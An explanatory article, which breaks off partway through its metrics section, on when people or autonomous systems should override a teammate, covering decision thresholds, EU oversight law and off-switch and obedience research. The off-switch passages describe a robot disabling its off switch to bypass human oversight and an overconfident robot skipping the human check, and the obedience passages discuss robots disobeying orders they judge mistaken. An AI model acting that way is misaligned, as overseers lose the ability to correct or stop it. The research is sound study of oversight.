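# Overriding a teammate in teams of people and autonomous systems: when to step in, how, and how to tell whether it helped

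## What it means to intervene in a teammate's work

Many people now work alongside machines that choose some of their own actions, such as driver-assistance systems, warehouse software that orders stock, and drones that search buildings. Researchers call such a group a human-AI or human-autonomy team. Its members depend on one another to finish a shared task, and each can make a mistake that another could notice. Researchers who study intervention in these teams ask when the member who notices the mistake should step in, how far to go, and whose decision should stand if the two disagree. Either a person or a machine can intervene. For example, a driver and an automatic brake can each overrule the other.

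In a hypothetical search of a partly collapsed building, a drone flies along a corridor and looks into each room for survivors. It plans its route from a map it shares with the human rescuers and skips any room marked as cleared. The drone is about to fly past one of these rooms, but a rescuer on the floor below knows that two people took shelter there after the first search party left.

An intervention is anything the rescuer does that changes what the drone is doing or about to do. She is the intervener and the drone is the acting member. An override is an intervention that blocks or replaces the acting member's action without its consent. A takeover is an override in which the intervener performs the task for a time, as when the rescuer overrides the drone by steering it into the room herself. The handback is her return of the controls to the drone. Authority is the recognised right to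 have one's decision stand when members disagree.

A drone can be said to consent when its own planning software takes the rescuer's message into account and produces a new route. If she reports two people in the room, her message is a warning if the software weighs it against the map, but an override if the software has to follow whatever she sends.

Not everyone accepts that a drone can be a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would rather designers call such machines "supertools" or "active appliances", so that users don't expect too much of them and remember that the machines serve their goals. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (National Academies, 2022) discusses his objection but keeps the word "team" because of how the work fits together. A soldier relies on a map or a helmet, but neither acts independently or has a role that others must coordinate with. The report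 contrasts these with the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, where soldiers, police, trained dogs and drones had interdependent roles in one operation, and nobody needed the dogs to search as a person would. It also rejects the idea that teammates must be equal in capability, responsibility or authority, so calling a drone a teammate doesn't settle whose decision should stand.

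### Why team research counts it as cooperation

Team researchers class much intervention in a teammate's work as help, though in ordinary speech the word suggests distrust. *A temporally based framework and taxonomy of team processes* (Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro, 2001) lists backup behaviour among the processes by which teams reach their goals. UC San Diego's *Team Monitoring/Backup Behavior* reproduces the paper's definition, which has three forms: giving a teammate verbal feedback or coaching, helping the teammate carry out an action, and taking on a task and completing it for the teammate. For example, the rescuer could tell the drone that the mark is old, open a jammed door so that it can get in, or search the room herself.

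These acts are cooperative because of their aim. Porter, Gogus and Yu (2010), in *When Does Teamwork Translate Into Improved Team Performance?*, define backing up as effort that a member chooses to give so that a teammate can reach the goals of that teammate's own role. The drone's role is to find survivors, and it fails in that role if it skips the room. Marks and colleagues, quoted by Porter and colleagues, argue that if members do not look out for each other, "the team will fail when any one member fails". Backup behaviour and override only partly overlap, because a teammate may welcome or even request that someone else do its task. Doing the task is a takeover, and therefore an override, only when the teammate has not agreed.

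Help of this kind usually starts with monitoring, or watching how teammates are doing. Porter and colleagues distinguish monitoring from backing up because monitoring takes only attention, while backing up also takes action and so leaves the helper less time for her own work. Either can occur without the other, as when a member watches a colleague struggle and does nothing, or helps on request without having watched.

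The three forms of help also differ in how much the helper must know. To coach the drone, the rescuer has to know its planned route and the one fact that makes the route wrong. To assist it without getting in its way, she must also know how far it has got and what it cannot do for itself. Doing the drone's task for it requires the most knowledge, because she takes over the whole flight and must know the drone's position, its battery level, the obstacles, and the rooms still to search.

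### From a question to a takeover

The ways of stepping in form a rough scale, according to how much of the decision they leave with the acting member.

The lightest intervention is to ask a question. Asking "Why are you skipping that room?" changes nothing by itself, but the answer may reveal that the drone has already looked in through a broken wall and that the rescuer's information was out of date. Warning a teammate supplies a missing fact without taking over the decision. Blocking prevents an action without substituting another, as when the rescuer holds the drone at the door. This gives her more time to decide, but it also delays the search. Correcting substitutes a particular action, such as ordering the drone into the room, after which the drone carries on by itself. In a takeover, the rescuer flies the drone herself.

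Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, orders interventions differently, by the mental effort they demand of the person who intervenes. He has in mind people stepping into the work of AI systems, and he covers both machines that run continuously, such as cars, and software that decides one case at a time. His six levels, with his own examples, are these:

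| Level | What the user does | In continuous control | In decisions on cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process or rejects a decision, and lets the system resume later | Pauses automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Delays one order of goods until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control, or changes a single decision | Drives by hand past a construction site | Enters the special requirements of an emergency |
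| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present situation | Lowers the speed through a scenic landscape | Enters a rule that certain deliveries no longer have priority |
| 4 | Makes such a change as an experiment and watches the effect | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Keeps a route planner off one road to see whether transport gets faster |
| 5 | Makes such a change for a coming period or a type of future case | Reduces the watering system for some days | Delays a type of order until a supplier has updated its warranties |
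| 6 | Influences several linked processes and minds the side effects | Postpones several energy-hungry processes at home until the sun is back | Holds an order until a court has ruled, although other deliveries depend on it |

The more planning an intervention requires, the higher its level. Herrmann took this criterion from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan and check their actions. He acknowledges that he derived the levels by analysis and did not test them on users.

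His order and the scale from asking to takeover can rank the same two acts in opposite ways. Pausing the drone is about the easiest thing the rescuer can do, but it takes the decision away from the drone entirely. Explaining why the mark is out of date takes her more thought and leaves the drone free to act on the explanation. A hurried person may therefore choose the blunter act because it takes less effort.

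### Temporary by design

Herrmann uses "intervention" more narrowly than team research does, because he requires it to be temporary. After a set time or some event, the system resumes the process, and the user can see that it has.

An emergency stop is an override in the broad sense used for teams, but it has no built-in handback. Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in trucks, which prevents rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front of a truck, the assistant may brake against the driver's wishes. Some drivers therefore switch it off near junctions and sometimes forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that would suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it would resume and signal its return. The assistant would stay active in the background, and could even be designed to end the intervention early if the driver's own control was leading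 into danger. Restarting after a full stop can also be slow and costly, so people avoid the button, let a doubtful process run on, or find an unofficial way around it.

Reconfiguration differs from intervention because its effect lasts. In Herrmann's example, someone who adjusts an office coffee machine to get a stronger cup has intervened if the next person finds the usual settings, but has reconfigured the machine if the next person gets strong coffee too. The distinction matters most when several people share a system, such as rescuers using the same drone. Sending the drone into one room wrongly marked "cleared" is an intervention, while changing its software so that every "cleared" mark expires after an hour is a reconfiguration that alters the search for everyone. Herrmann treats frequent, similar interventions as a sign that the system needs reconfiguring, which is one reason he wants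 systems to record each intervention and users to note why they made it.

His proposal remains largely unbuilt. He found individual features that fit it, such as the party mode of a heating system, but no complete interface, and he concedes that this makes the idea hard to test.

### Four outcomes

The rescuer either steps in or stays out, and the drone is either wrong or right, so there are four possible outcomes.

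| | The acting member was wrong | The acting member was right |
|---|---|---|
| The other member steps in | Warranted intervention | Needless intervention |
| The other member stays out | Missed intervention | Rightly staying out |

An intervention counts as missed only if someone could still have repaired the mistake. If the drone had already crashed, the rescuer had no chance to intervene. The grid also covers only the decision to step in, not how well it is carried out. The rescuer may be right to take the controls even if she then flies the drone into a door frame.

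Both kinds of error also occur in teams made up only of people. Porter and colleagues describe members who help a colleague with little need of it, simply because they want to be useful or because they can. Marks and colleagues thought this habit was likely to leave a team vulnerable. Porter and colleagues also describe members who see that a colleague needs help but withhold it, because they lack the skill, are unwilling to neglect their own tasks, or belong to a team that has decided to let the struggling member cope alone.

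Misplaced trust in machines produces the same two errors. Herrmann warns that people who trust a system less than its reliability deserves will put effort into unnecessary control, and that people who trust it too much run serious and costly risks. Machines also err in both ways. Systems that predict equipment failures often raise false alarms when a plant first introduces them, and a manager who obeyed every alarm would replace sound pumps. Since a needless intervention and a missed one rarely do equal harm, the intervention threshold, the probability of error at which stepping in becomes worthwhile, varies from task to task.

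### Ability, authority and responsibility

Suppose the rescuer doesn't intervene and the drone misses the two survivors. Before anyone blames her, they would have to ask whether she could have intervened, whether she had the authority to, and whether she was responsible for the result. The answers often differ. A rescuer whose radio is dead may have full authority over the drone but no way to exercise it. A volunteer who has picked up the spare controller can control the drone without being authorized to. The officer in charge may be responsible for the whole search without having seen the drone that day.

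The ability to intervene requires more than a working control. The National Academies list five conditions that a NATO working group set for meaningful human control of an AI system. The person must have freedom of choice, a way to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the capacity to predict what the system and its surroundings will do. Freedom of choice concerns authority, while the other four concern ability. A fast machine can take away most of those four even if the person keeps the formal right to overrule it.

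People may also have the authority to override a system but not feel able to use it. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or encourages that choice. For example, a technician who is allowed to ignore a maintenance alert may still follow it because nobody will blame her for an unnecessary repair.

People remain responsible even when a machine intervenes. Designers can give an automatic brake the ability and authority to overrule a driver, but they cannot make it answerable for a crash. The National Academies committee cites human legal and moral accountability as one reason researchers generally want a person in charge of the team. This argument is weaker when that person lacks the time or information to act, because holding her responsible then gives her a motive to prevent an accident that she has no way to prevent.

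### The legal duty in the European Union

The EU has made part of this law. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of July 2026), providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be able to choose not to use the system in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

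Most of these provisions concern ability. Article 14 mentions authority expressly in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, which says that nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The required stop is similar to Herrmann's emergency button, but the article has no rule on how a system should resume afterwards or when an overseer should use her powers.

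None of this applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't.

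## Decision models of when to step in and who should prevail

The AI Act leaves overseers to judge when the benefits of an override outweigh its drawbacks. They can use decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, to compare the average result of stepping in with the average result of staying out.

### The intervention threshold

Suppose the rescuer is now less sure of her facts. A neighbour thinks he saw two people go into the room marked as cleared, but he may have the wrong floor. The drone is about to fly past, and she can stop it and send it in. Whether she should do so depends on five quantities:

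- p, the probability that the drone's action is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong action stands
- r, the chance that stepping in repairs the mistake
- h, the loss from overruling a right action
- k, the cost of stepping in, such as the attention it takes, which she pays whether the drone was wrong or right

If the drone is wrong, stepping in saves L with probability r, so the average gain is p·r·L. If the drone is right, she loses h, which happens with probability 1 − p. She should therefore step in when

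p·r·L > (1 − p)·h + k

Solving for p gives the intervention threshold:

p > (h + k) / (r·L + h)

Suppose losses are measured in points of mission score, which rates how well the whole team did its task. If L = 100, r = 0.8, h = 10 and k = 5, the threshold is 15/90, or about 0.17. At p = 0.2, stepping in gains an average of 16 points but loses an average of 8 from overruling right actions and another 5 from the act of stepping in, for a net gain of 3.

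The threshold is far below one half because a missed mistake does so much more harm than a needless intervention. If she steps in whenever p is 0.2, four in five of her interventions will be needless, but the team will still do better than if she stayed out. Anyone who judged her by the share of needless interventions would wrongly conclude that she interferes too much.

Changing one or more of the quantities moves the threshold:

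| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.17 |
| Stepping in repairs only three mistakes in ten (r = 0.3) | 0.38 |
| Overruling a right action costs 40 points (h = 40) | 0.38 |
| A wrong action costs only 20 points (L = 20) | 0.58 |
| She sends a warning instead (r = 0.5, h = 1, k = 2) | 0.06 |

If r·L is smaller than k, the threshold exceeds 1, so she should never step in, even if she is certain the drone is wrong.

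The last row assumes that a warning works less often than an override but does little harm if it is mistaken. The warning's low threshold only shows when it is better than doing nothing, so she still has to compare it with the override. At p = 0.2, the warning gains 7.2 points on average and the override gains 3. At p = 0.6, the warning gains 27.6 and the override gains 39. With these numbers, she should warn the drone when p is between 0.06 and about 0.31, and override it above that.

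### The same rule in a software assistant

Designers of office software faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when they began to build assistants that acted on their own initiative. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked inside Outlook. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program may take the next step. LookOut estimated from the text of an email how likely the user was to want to schedule something, and could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment.

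Horvitz assigns a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants the service. The expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are both straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The program should act only when that probability is above the point where the lines cross, which he calls p*.

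The rescuer's threshold is a special case of p*. In general, p* is the loss from acting when one shouldn't, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting when one should. For the rescuer, the loss is h + k and the gain is r·L − k, so p* = (h + k)/(r·L + h), as before.

LookOut could also ask the user whether she wanted an appointment. It did nothing when the probability that she wanted the service was low, asked when it was intermediate, and went ahead without asking when it was high. If she ignored the question, LookOut withdrew after a time that depended on that probability.

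Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less harmful. When LookOut couldn't identify a particular day, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the user to finish the job. In the rescuer's terms, this lowers h. A designer who can't improve an intervener's judgement may still be able to make its mistakes easier to undo, so that it can reasonably step in on weaker evidence.

### The value of waiting

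So far the rescuer has had to decide at once. Suppose instead that she can wait a short time for the drone to turn its camera towards the door and show her whether anyone is inside. By then the drone will be further along the corridor and harder to bring back, so r will have fallen from 0.8 to 0.6.

If she waits, she steps in only when the drone is wrong. At p = 0.2, waiting is therefore worth 0.2 × (0.6 × 100 − 5) = 11 points, compared with 3 for stepping in at once. Waiting is better because she avoids needless interventions, and it stays better until r falls to 0.2, where the two options are equal.

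The better she expects her information to become, the stronger the case for waiting. If the picture is blurred, so that she recognises nine in ten wrong actions but also mistakes one in ten right actions for wrong ones, waiting is worth 8.7 points instead of 11. The case for waiting is weaker when she is already fairly sure. With a clear picture and r at 0.6, she should step in at once if p is above about 0.43, because the lower chance of repair then outweighs the benefit of avoiding needless interventions.

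A member who should not step in yet may still have reason to wait and keep watching. At p = 0.1, an immediate override would lose 6 points on average, but waiting for the picture would gain 5.5.

Another reason to wait, according to Horvitz, is that an interruption may be less distracting a little later. That would lower k even if nothing new is learned in the meantime. These calculations set a standard for good timing, but only experiments can show how people actually time their takeovers.

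### Planning for a teammate who does not answer

Asking a teammate means waiting for an answer that may never come. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) addresses this problem in Electric Elves, a system of software agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with everyday arrangements. Each user had an agent called Friday that, among other things, had to decide whether the user would reach a meeting on time. Friday could decide by itself or ask the user.

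The first version of Friday learned from users' past choices when to ask them for a decision. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, sometimes while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided for itself. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned left out the nuisance to everyone else.

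Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with transfer-of-control strategies, which are plans made in advance for who decides, how long to wait and what happens if no answer comes. They write H(5)A for a strategy that gives the human five minutes and then returns the decision to the agent. A strategy can also include a step, written D, that allows more time by changing the team's arrangements, such as postponing a meeting.

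In this model, the value of a strategy depends on the quality of each member's decision, the chance that the member answers by a given time, how much the team loses by waiting, and the benefits and drawbacks of buying time. Suppose the user's decision is worth 40 points and the agent's is worth 15. The user answers within five minutes with probability 0.7, and the team loses an average of 2 points by waiting if she answers and 5 if she doesn't. The strategy H(5)A, which gives the user five minutes before the agent decides, is then worth 0.7 × 38 + 0.3 × 10, or 29.6 points, about twice what the agent achieves alone. If the chance of an answer drops to 0.1, the strategy is worth only 12.8 points, less than the agent's 15, so the agent should decide at once.

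Scerri and colleagues show that an agent should take a decision back from the user once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If each minute of waiting does no more harm than the one before, and the user is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, then the situation after five minutes is the same as at the start. An agent that was right to ask is then right to keep waiting, and a time limit only makes the outcome worse. Time limits help when each minute of delay does more harm than the one before, as when a room full of people is waiting.

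No single strategy was best in every case. For a small meeting with the user in her office, their model assigned a value of 14.8 to an immediate decision by the agent, −277 to waiting for her indefinitely, and 41.9 to asking her first and then taking the decision back. Also postponing the meeting raised that last value only to 42.05. For a large meeting in which she was a passive participant and was away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding immediately (both 14.6), and adding a postponement cut the value to 7.7. The low value of waiting indefinitely is due in large part to their assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially.

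They also ran simulations with randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. When the harm grew fast, the agent did best to give that member a brief chance to decide and then decide for itself. Longer plans worked better when the harm grew at a rate between these extremes.

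Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays without asking. Users kept some control over when an agent decided alone, because they could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require the agent to ask. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier disasters, though it sometimes asked a few minutes too soon. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because they compared versions used one after the other, and some of the users were developers of the system.

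The Friday agents gave up decisions willingly, so most of these transfers were not overrides. But someone who is thinking of overriding a teammate can plan in the same way. The rescuer could hold the drone at the door (her D step), ask the officer who searched the room, and send the drone in herself if he hasn't answered in twenty seconds.

### When each interruption has a price

In a larger team, each member may act sensibly and the team may still fail. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) gives the example of a police officer and a firefighter after a flood. Repairing either of two bridges would free the people stranded beyond them, but each repair needs both rescuers. They can't see each other from a distance, so they may go to different bridges.

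Seo and colleagues' program acts like a sports coach who sees the whole field. It learns from recordings how team members behave, infers which job each member is heading for, and can recommend a better combination of jobs. It aims to maximise the team's total reward minus a penalty c for the distraction and other side effects of each intervention.

At each moment the program calculates what Seo and colleagues call regret, which is the team's expected reward under the best combination of intentions minus its expected reward under the present one. The program intervenes when the benefit, regret minus c, exceeds a chosen margin. If the team can expect 6 points with both rescuers heading for the same bridge and 2 under their present intentions, the regret is 4. With c = 1 the benefit is 3, so the program intervenes if the margin is below 3.

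The rule has no separate term for the harm of overruling members who were right, so the program may intervene needlessly when it misjudges their intentions. Seo and colleagues therefore tried two cautious variants. In one, the program intervenes only if its best guess about the members' intentions is probable enough. In the other, it adds up the probabilities of all the possible intentions that call for intervention, and intervenes if the total is above 50%.

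Seo and colleagues tested the method on simulated teams in four tasks, two about moving objects and two about emergencies. The program inferred intentions correctly over 80% of the time in two tasks and about 60% in the other two. With a suitable margin, it improved the team's performance in all four with relatively few interventions. Constant direction produced the highest task reward but required far more interventions. No variant was best in every case, so they recommend choosing among them by simulating the team.

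The simulated members accepted every recommendation, which makes the results look better than they should. For example, an intervention that always deducts 1 point and recovers 3 when members follow it would gain 2 points if they always did, but lose 0.25 points on average if they followed it only a quarter of the time.

*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) studies teams in which only one member is in control at a time, such as a driver and an autonomous driving system. A software manager steps in only when the team breaks a preset limit, for example by coming too close to another vehicle. It then chooses which member should have control, and may leave the same one in control if the alternative looks worse.

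The manager learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In the version that Fuchs, Passarella and Conti give in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024), the reward at the end of a task is

1 − tanh(ν·ρ) if the team reached its goal, and −tanh(ν·ρ) if it did not

Here ρ is the number of interventions and ν sets how heavily they count. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty grows with each intervention but never reaches 1. Any success therefore scores higher than any failure.

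The manager may still accept a greater risk of failure to avoid interventions, because it learns from averages. Suppose one way of running the team succeeds 90% of the time with ten interventions, and another succeeds 80% of the time with two. If ν is 0.1, the first earns about 0.14 on average and the second about 0.60, so the manager learns to prefer the less reliable one. If ν is 0.01, the averages are about 0.80 and 0.78, so it learns to prefer the more reliable one. Whoever sets ν must therefore decide, before the manager starts learning, how many more failures to accept in exchange for fewer interventions.

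In simulated driving, Fuchs and colleagues found that some teams with a manager performed up to about 187% as well as their best member alone. The improvement came in teams whose members were more evenly matched. When one member was much better than the other, the manager learned to recognise which was better. In simple grid mazes, where the best possible solution is known, they found that the manager's choices were usually perfect or close to it.

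The rescuer estimates the probability of a mistake to decide whether to consider stepping in, while the manager waits until the team crosses a boundary. A boundary is easier to check than a probability, but someone has to decide where to set it. If it is too close to the danger, the manager may have no time to correct a mistake, and if it is too far away, the manager will keep interrupting members who had the situation under control.

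### Whose judgement should stand

In each of these models, one party decides whether to step in, and whether the acting member should give way is hardly considered. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the acting member's decision. A robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight, for example by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly how much she would value the action.

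Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The average results are as follows:

| The robot's choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for a human who never errs | 6 |
| Waits for a human who errs one time in ten | 5 |
| Waits for a human who errs four times in ten | 2 |

Waiting for a faultless human is worth 6 because she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. If she errs with probability e in either direction, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if she errs less than 40% of the time. This threshold equals the probability that the action is bad. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would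 be by acting alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if the action might be either good or bad. Waiting helps because her decision is evidence of what she values. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot could ignore her without loss. A robot that is certain of the action's value has nothing to learn from her, so it should defer only if she never errs.

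The human in their model can make mistakes, and she makes them more often when less is at stake. For example, a person who wrongly blocks or permits an action about 27% of the time when it is worth 10 points either way would do so about 47% of the time if it were worth only 1 point. Deferring to such a person is safer than one would expect from her overall error rate, because she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake.

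Some people should not be able to switch off an autonomous system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the child could not tell whether something was wrong with the driving. Their argument is about the child's judgement, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Making a robot very unsure of what people want can keep it deferential, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it can also make the robot less useful. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the result as a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem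 as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates what the human values from signals she sends about her preferences. If she sometimes errs, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave its switch alone. By the numbers above, a robot with 40% uncertainty still does better by acting when the human errs half the time.

The weakness of any such rule is that the acting member has to judge its own reliability. Suppose the robot estimates the chance of a bad action at 5% when it is really 40%, and the human errs one time in ten. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it acts. At the true 40%, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5, so the robot's overconfidence has made it skip the human check that would have corrected it.

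One remedy is to fix authority in advance, as aviation does for pilots who receive opposite instructions from a controller and an onboard collision-avoidance system. A fixed rule will sometimes favour the wrong party. If the human in the example erred half the time, always deferring to her would be worth 1 instead of 2. This loss is smaller than the 3 points the overconfident robot gave up, but with other numbers it could be larger.

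The game also covers only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, learning more, and then deciding for itself.

### What strict obedience costs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extend the question from a single veto to a series of orders. At each step a human gives a robot an order, and the robot decides whether to comply. Both want the same result, but only the human knows what she values, and she sometimes gives a poor order. The robot can use inverse reinforcement learning to work out her preferences from her past orders.

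Milli and colleagues measure a robot's autonomy advantage, the average extra reward it earns over a robot that always obeys. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. They prove that the best possible robot has a positive advantage if the human is not perfectly rational. Because the best possible robot can still choose to follow any order, using everything it has learned cannot make it worse off on average.

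Suppose the rescuer has sent the drone to the nearest unsearched room nine times in a row and then orders it to the farthest. She probably pressed the wrong button, and the drone would probably be doing what she meant if it went to the nearest room anyway. If one in five of her orders is a mistake that loses 10 points, a drone that always obeys loses up to 2 points per order on average. When she makes more mistakes, the drone can gain more by disobeying, but it also needs longer to learn her preferences because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

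Milli and colleagues then question their own result because it depends on the robot having the right model of the human. Perhaps the rescuer chose the farthest room because she heard a voice there. If the drone's model covers distance but not sound, it will treat her good order as a mistake. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out something the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed too often, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

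How the robot estimates the human's preferences also matters. A simple method is to pick the preferences that make the human's past orders most likely. A robot using this method always follows the first order if some preferences could make that order the best choice. Its actions don't change if it misjudges how error-prone the human is, whereas the theoretically best robot's actions can.

Milli and colleagues use the first property to test the robot's model. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks how often its model would have agreed with an order after seeing only that order. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. This raised the robot's reward when features were missing from its model and did not lower it when none were.

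Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now and only later decide for themselves which orders to follow. The evidence for the details comes from simulated people whose mistakes followed a simple formula, and the researchers acknowledge that real people's mistakes do not. Their main argument also applies when software gives instructions to a person. She too must choose whether to obey, and she may mistake a good instruction for an error because she doesn't know the reason for it.

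### What an intervener rarely knows

All these calculations need numbers that the rescuer would have to guess in a few seconds. Near the threshold, modest errors change the answer. At p = 0.2, her expected gain of 3 points disappears if the chance of repair is 0.65 instead of 0.8, or if overruling a right action loses 14 points instead of 10. In clearer cases the errors matter much less, so she can often do without exact numbers. At p = 0.6, stepping in is still worthwhile if it works only one time in six.

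The probability of a mistake is hard to estimate without a record of similar cases. Horvitz trained LookOut's first classifier on about 1,000 messages, and Seo and colleagues trained their program on 500 recorded runs of each task to model how a team behaved. A rescuer in an unfamiliar building has no such record. She may also be relying on the same outdated map as the drone, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the drone is right.

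The chance that stepping in will repair the problem depends partly on the skill of the person who steps in, which most of the models take for granted. Scerri and colleagues assumed that a user who answered would answer correctly. In the off-switch game, switching the robot off always leads to a safe result worth 0, but stopping a drone over a stairwell or a car on a motorway may cause a new accident.

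Losses are no easier to state, because they must share one scale. Seo and colleagues set the loss from an intervention to zero in their two emergency tasks because they saw no sensible way to weigh interruptions against people rescued. In these models, the team also has a single goal. If the drone belonged to a company that wanted to protect it from damage, the drone's deference to the rescuer would need another justification.

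Most of the models also leave out how teammates adapt to intervention. Some Electric Elves users began arriving a minute or two early so that their agents wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. A teammate might also become careless because someone else always steps in. Either response would change p, so an intervener who relied on her old estimate would be using the wrong threshold.

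People correct these estimates only slowly through experience, because they see only the result of the option they chose. If the rescuer sends the drone into the room and it finds nobody, she learns that the intervention was needless. But if she takes the controls and avoids a collision, she may never learn whether the drone would have avoided it without her.

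## How to measure whether an intervention helped

To know whether the rescuer helped, someone reviewing the search afterwards would have to compare the team's mission score with the counterfactual outcome, the result if she had done the opposite. Neither the reviewer nor the rescuer can observe both, so researchers use substitutes. The simplest is to count interventions, which takes only a log of who did what. The most demanding are experiments that estimate the effect on the mission score. Measures that are easier to collect are usually weaker evidence of whether the team was better off.

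### Counting interventions

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they completed web tasks with a software agent, such as finding a flight within a budget. They define an intervention event as an unbroken run of steps in which the person acts instead of the agent, and they describe each person's behaviour over all of that person's tasks with four numbers:

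- frequency = intervention events / all actions
- intensity = the person's actions / the agent's actions
- position = the average of (step number / length of the task) over the person's actions
- handback rate = events after which the agent acts again / all events

Suppose a search takes 20 actions. The rescuer flies the drone for actions 5 and 6, gives it back, and takes it again from action 17 until the search ends. Her frequency is 2/20, or 0.10, and her intensity is 6/14, or 0.43. Her average position is 0.71, which means she acted mostly late in the task, and her handback rate is 0.5.

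These numbers are easy to misread. In one of their tables, Guo and colleagues describe intensity as the person's share of all actions, which for the rescuer would be 6/20, or 0.30, so anyone comparing two reports should check the denominator. The rescuer's handback rate of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean she was reluctant to return control, because her second takeover may have finished the job. The rate also counts a handback as complete even if she takes the drone back one step later. Because an event consists of the person's own actions, the numbers leave out questions and warnings.

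The main weakness of these four measures is that they would be the same whether the rescuer found two survivors or crashed the drone. A falling count is also ambiguous, because the drone may have improved, the buildings may have become easier to search, or the rescuer may have stopped watching. Counts of how often test drivers take control of self-driving cars have the same problem.

Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, reviewed more than 100 measures and recommended ten for general use, including interventions. They hypothesize that a team's performance rises and then falls as interventions increase. In their example of a software tutor, too many interventions interrupt learning and too few let the student repeat earlier mistakes. They drew this inverted-U curve without data and asked for more studies.

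Decision theory predicts the same shape if the intervener deals with the most probable mistakes first. Each further intervention is then less likely to be warranted, and the total gain peaks where the probability of a mistake falls to the intervention threshold. The position of the peak depends on how often the acting member errs, and if it never errs, the total gain only falls as interventions increase. You therefore can't tell from a count of 60 interventions whether a team should intervene more or less. Comparing teams doesn't solve this either. Teams in difficulty need more help, so frequent intervention could go with poor scores even if every intervention helped.

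### Right and wrong interventions

A reviewer who can tell which actions were wrong can sort the interventions into warranted and needless ones and count the missed ones. Two standard measures follow:

- precision = warranted interventions / all interventions
- recall = warranted interventions / (warranted + missed interventions)

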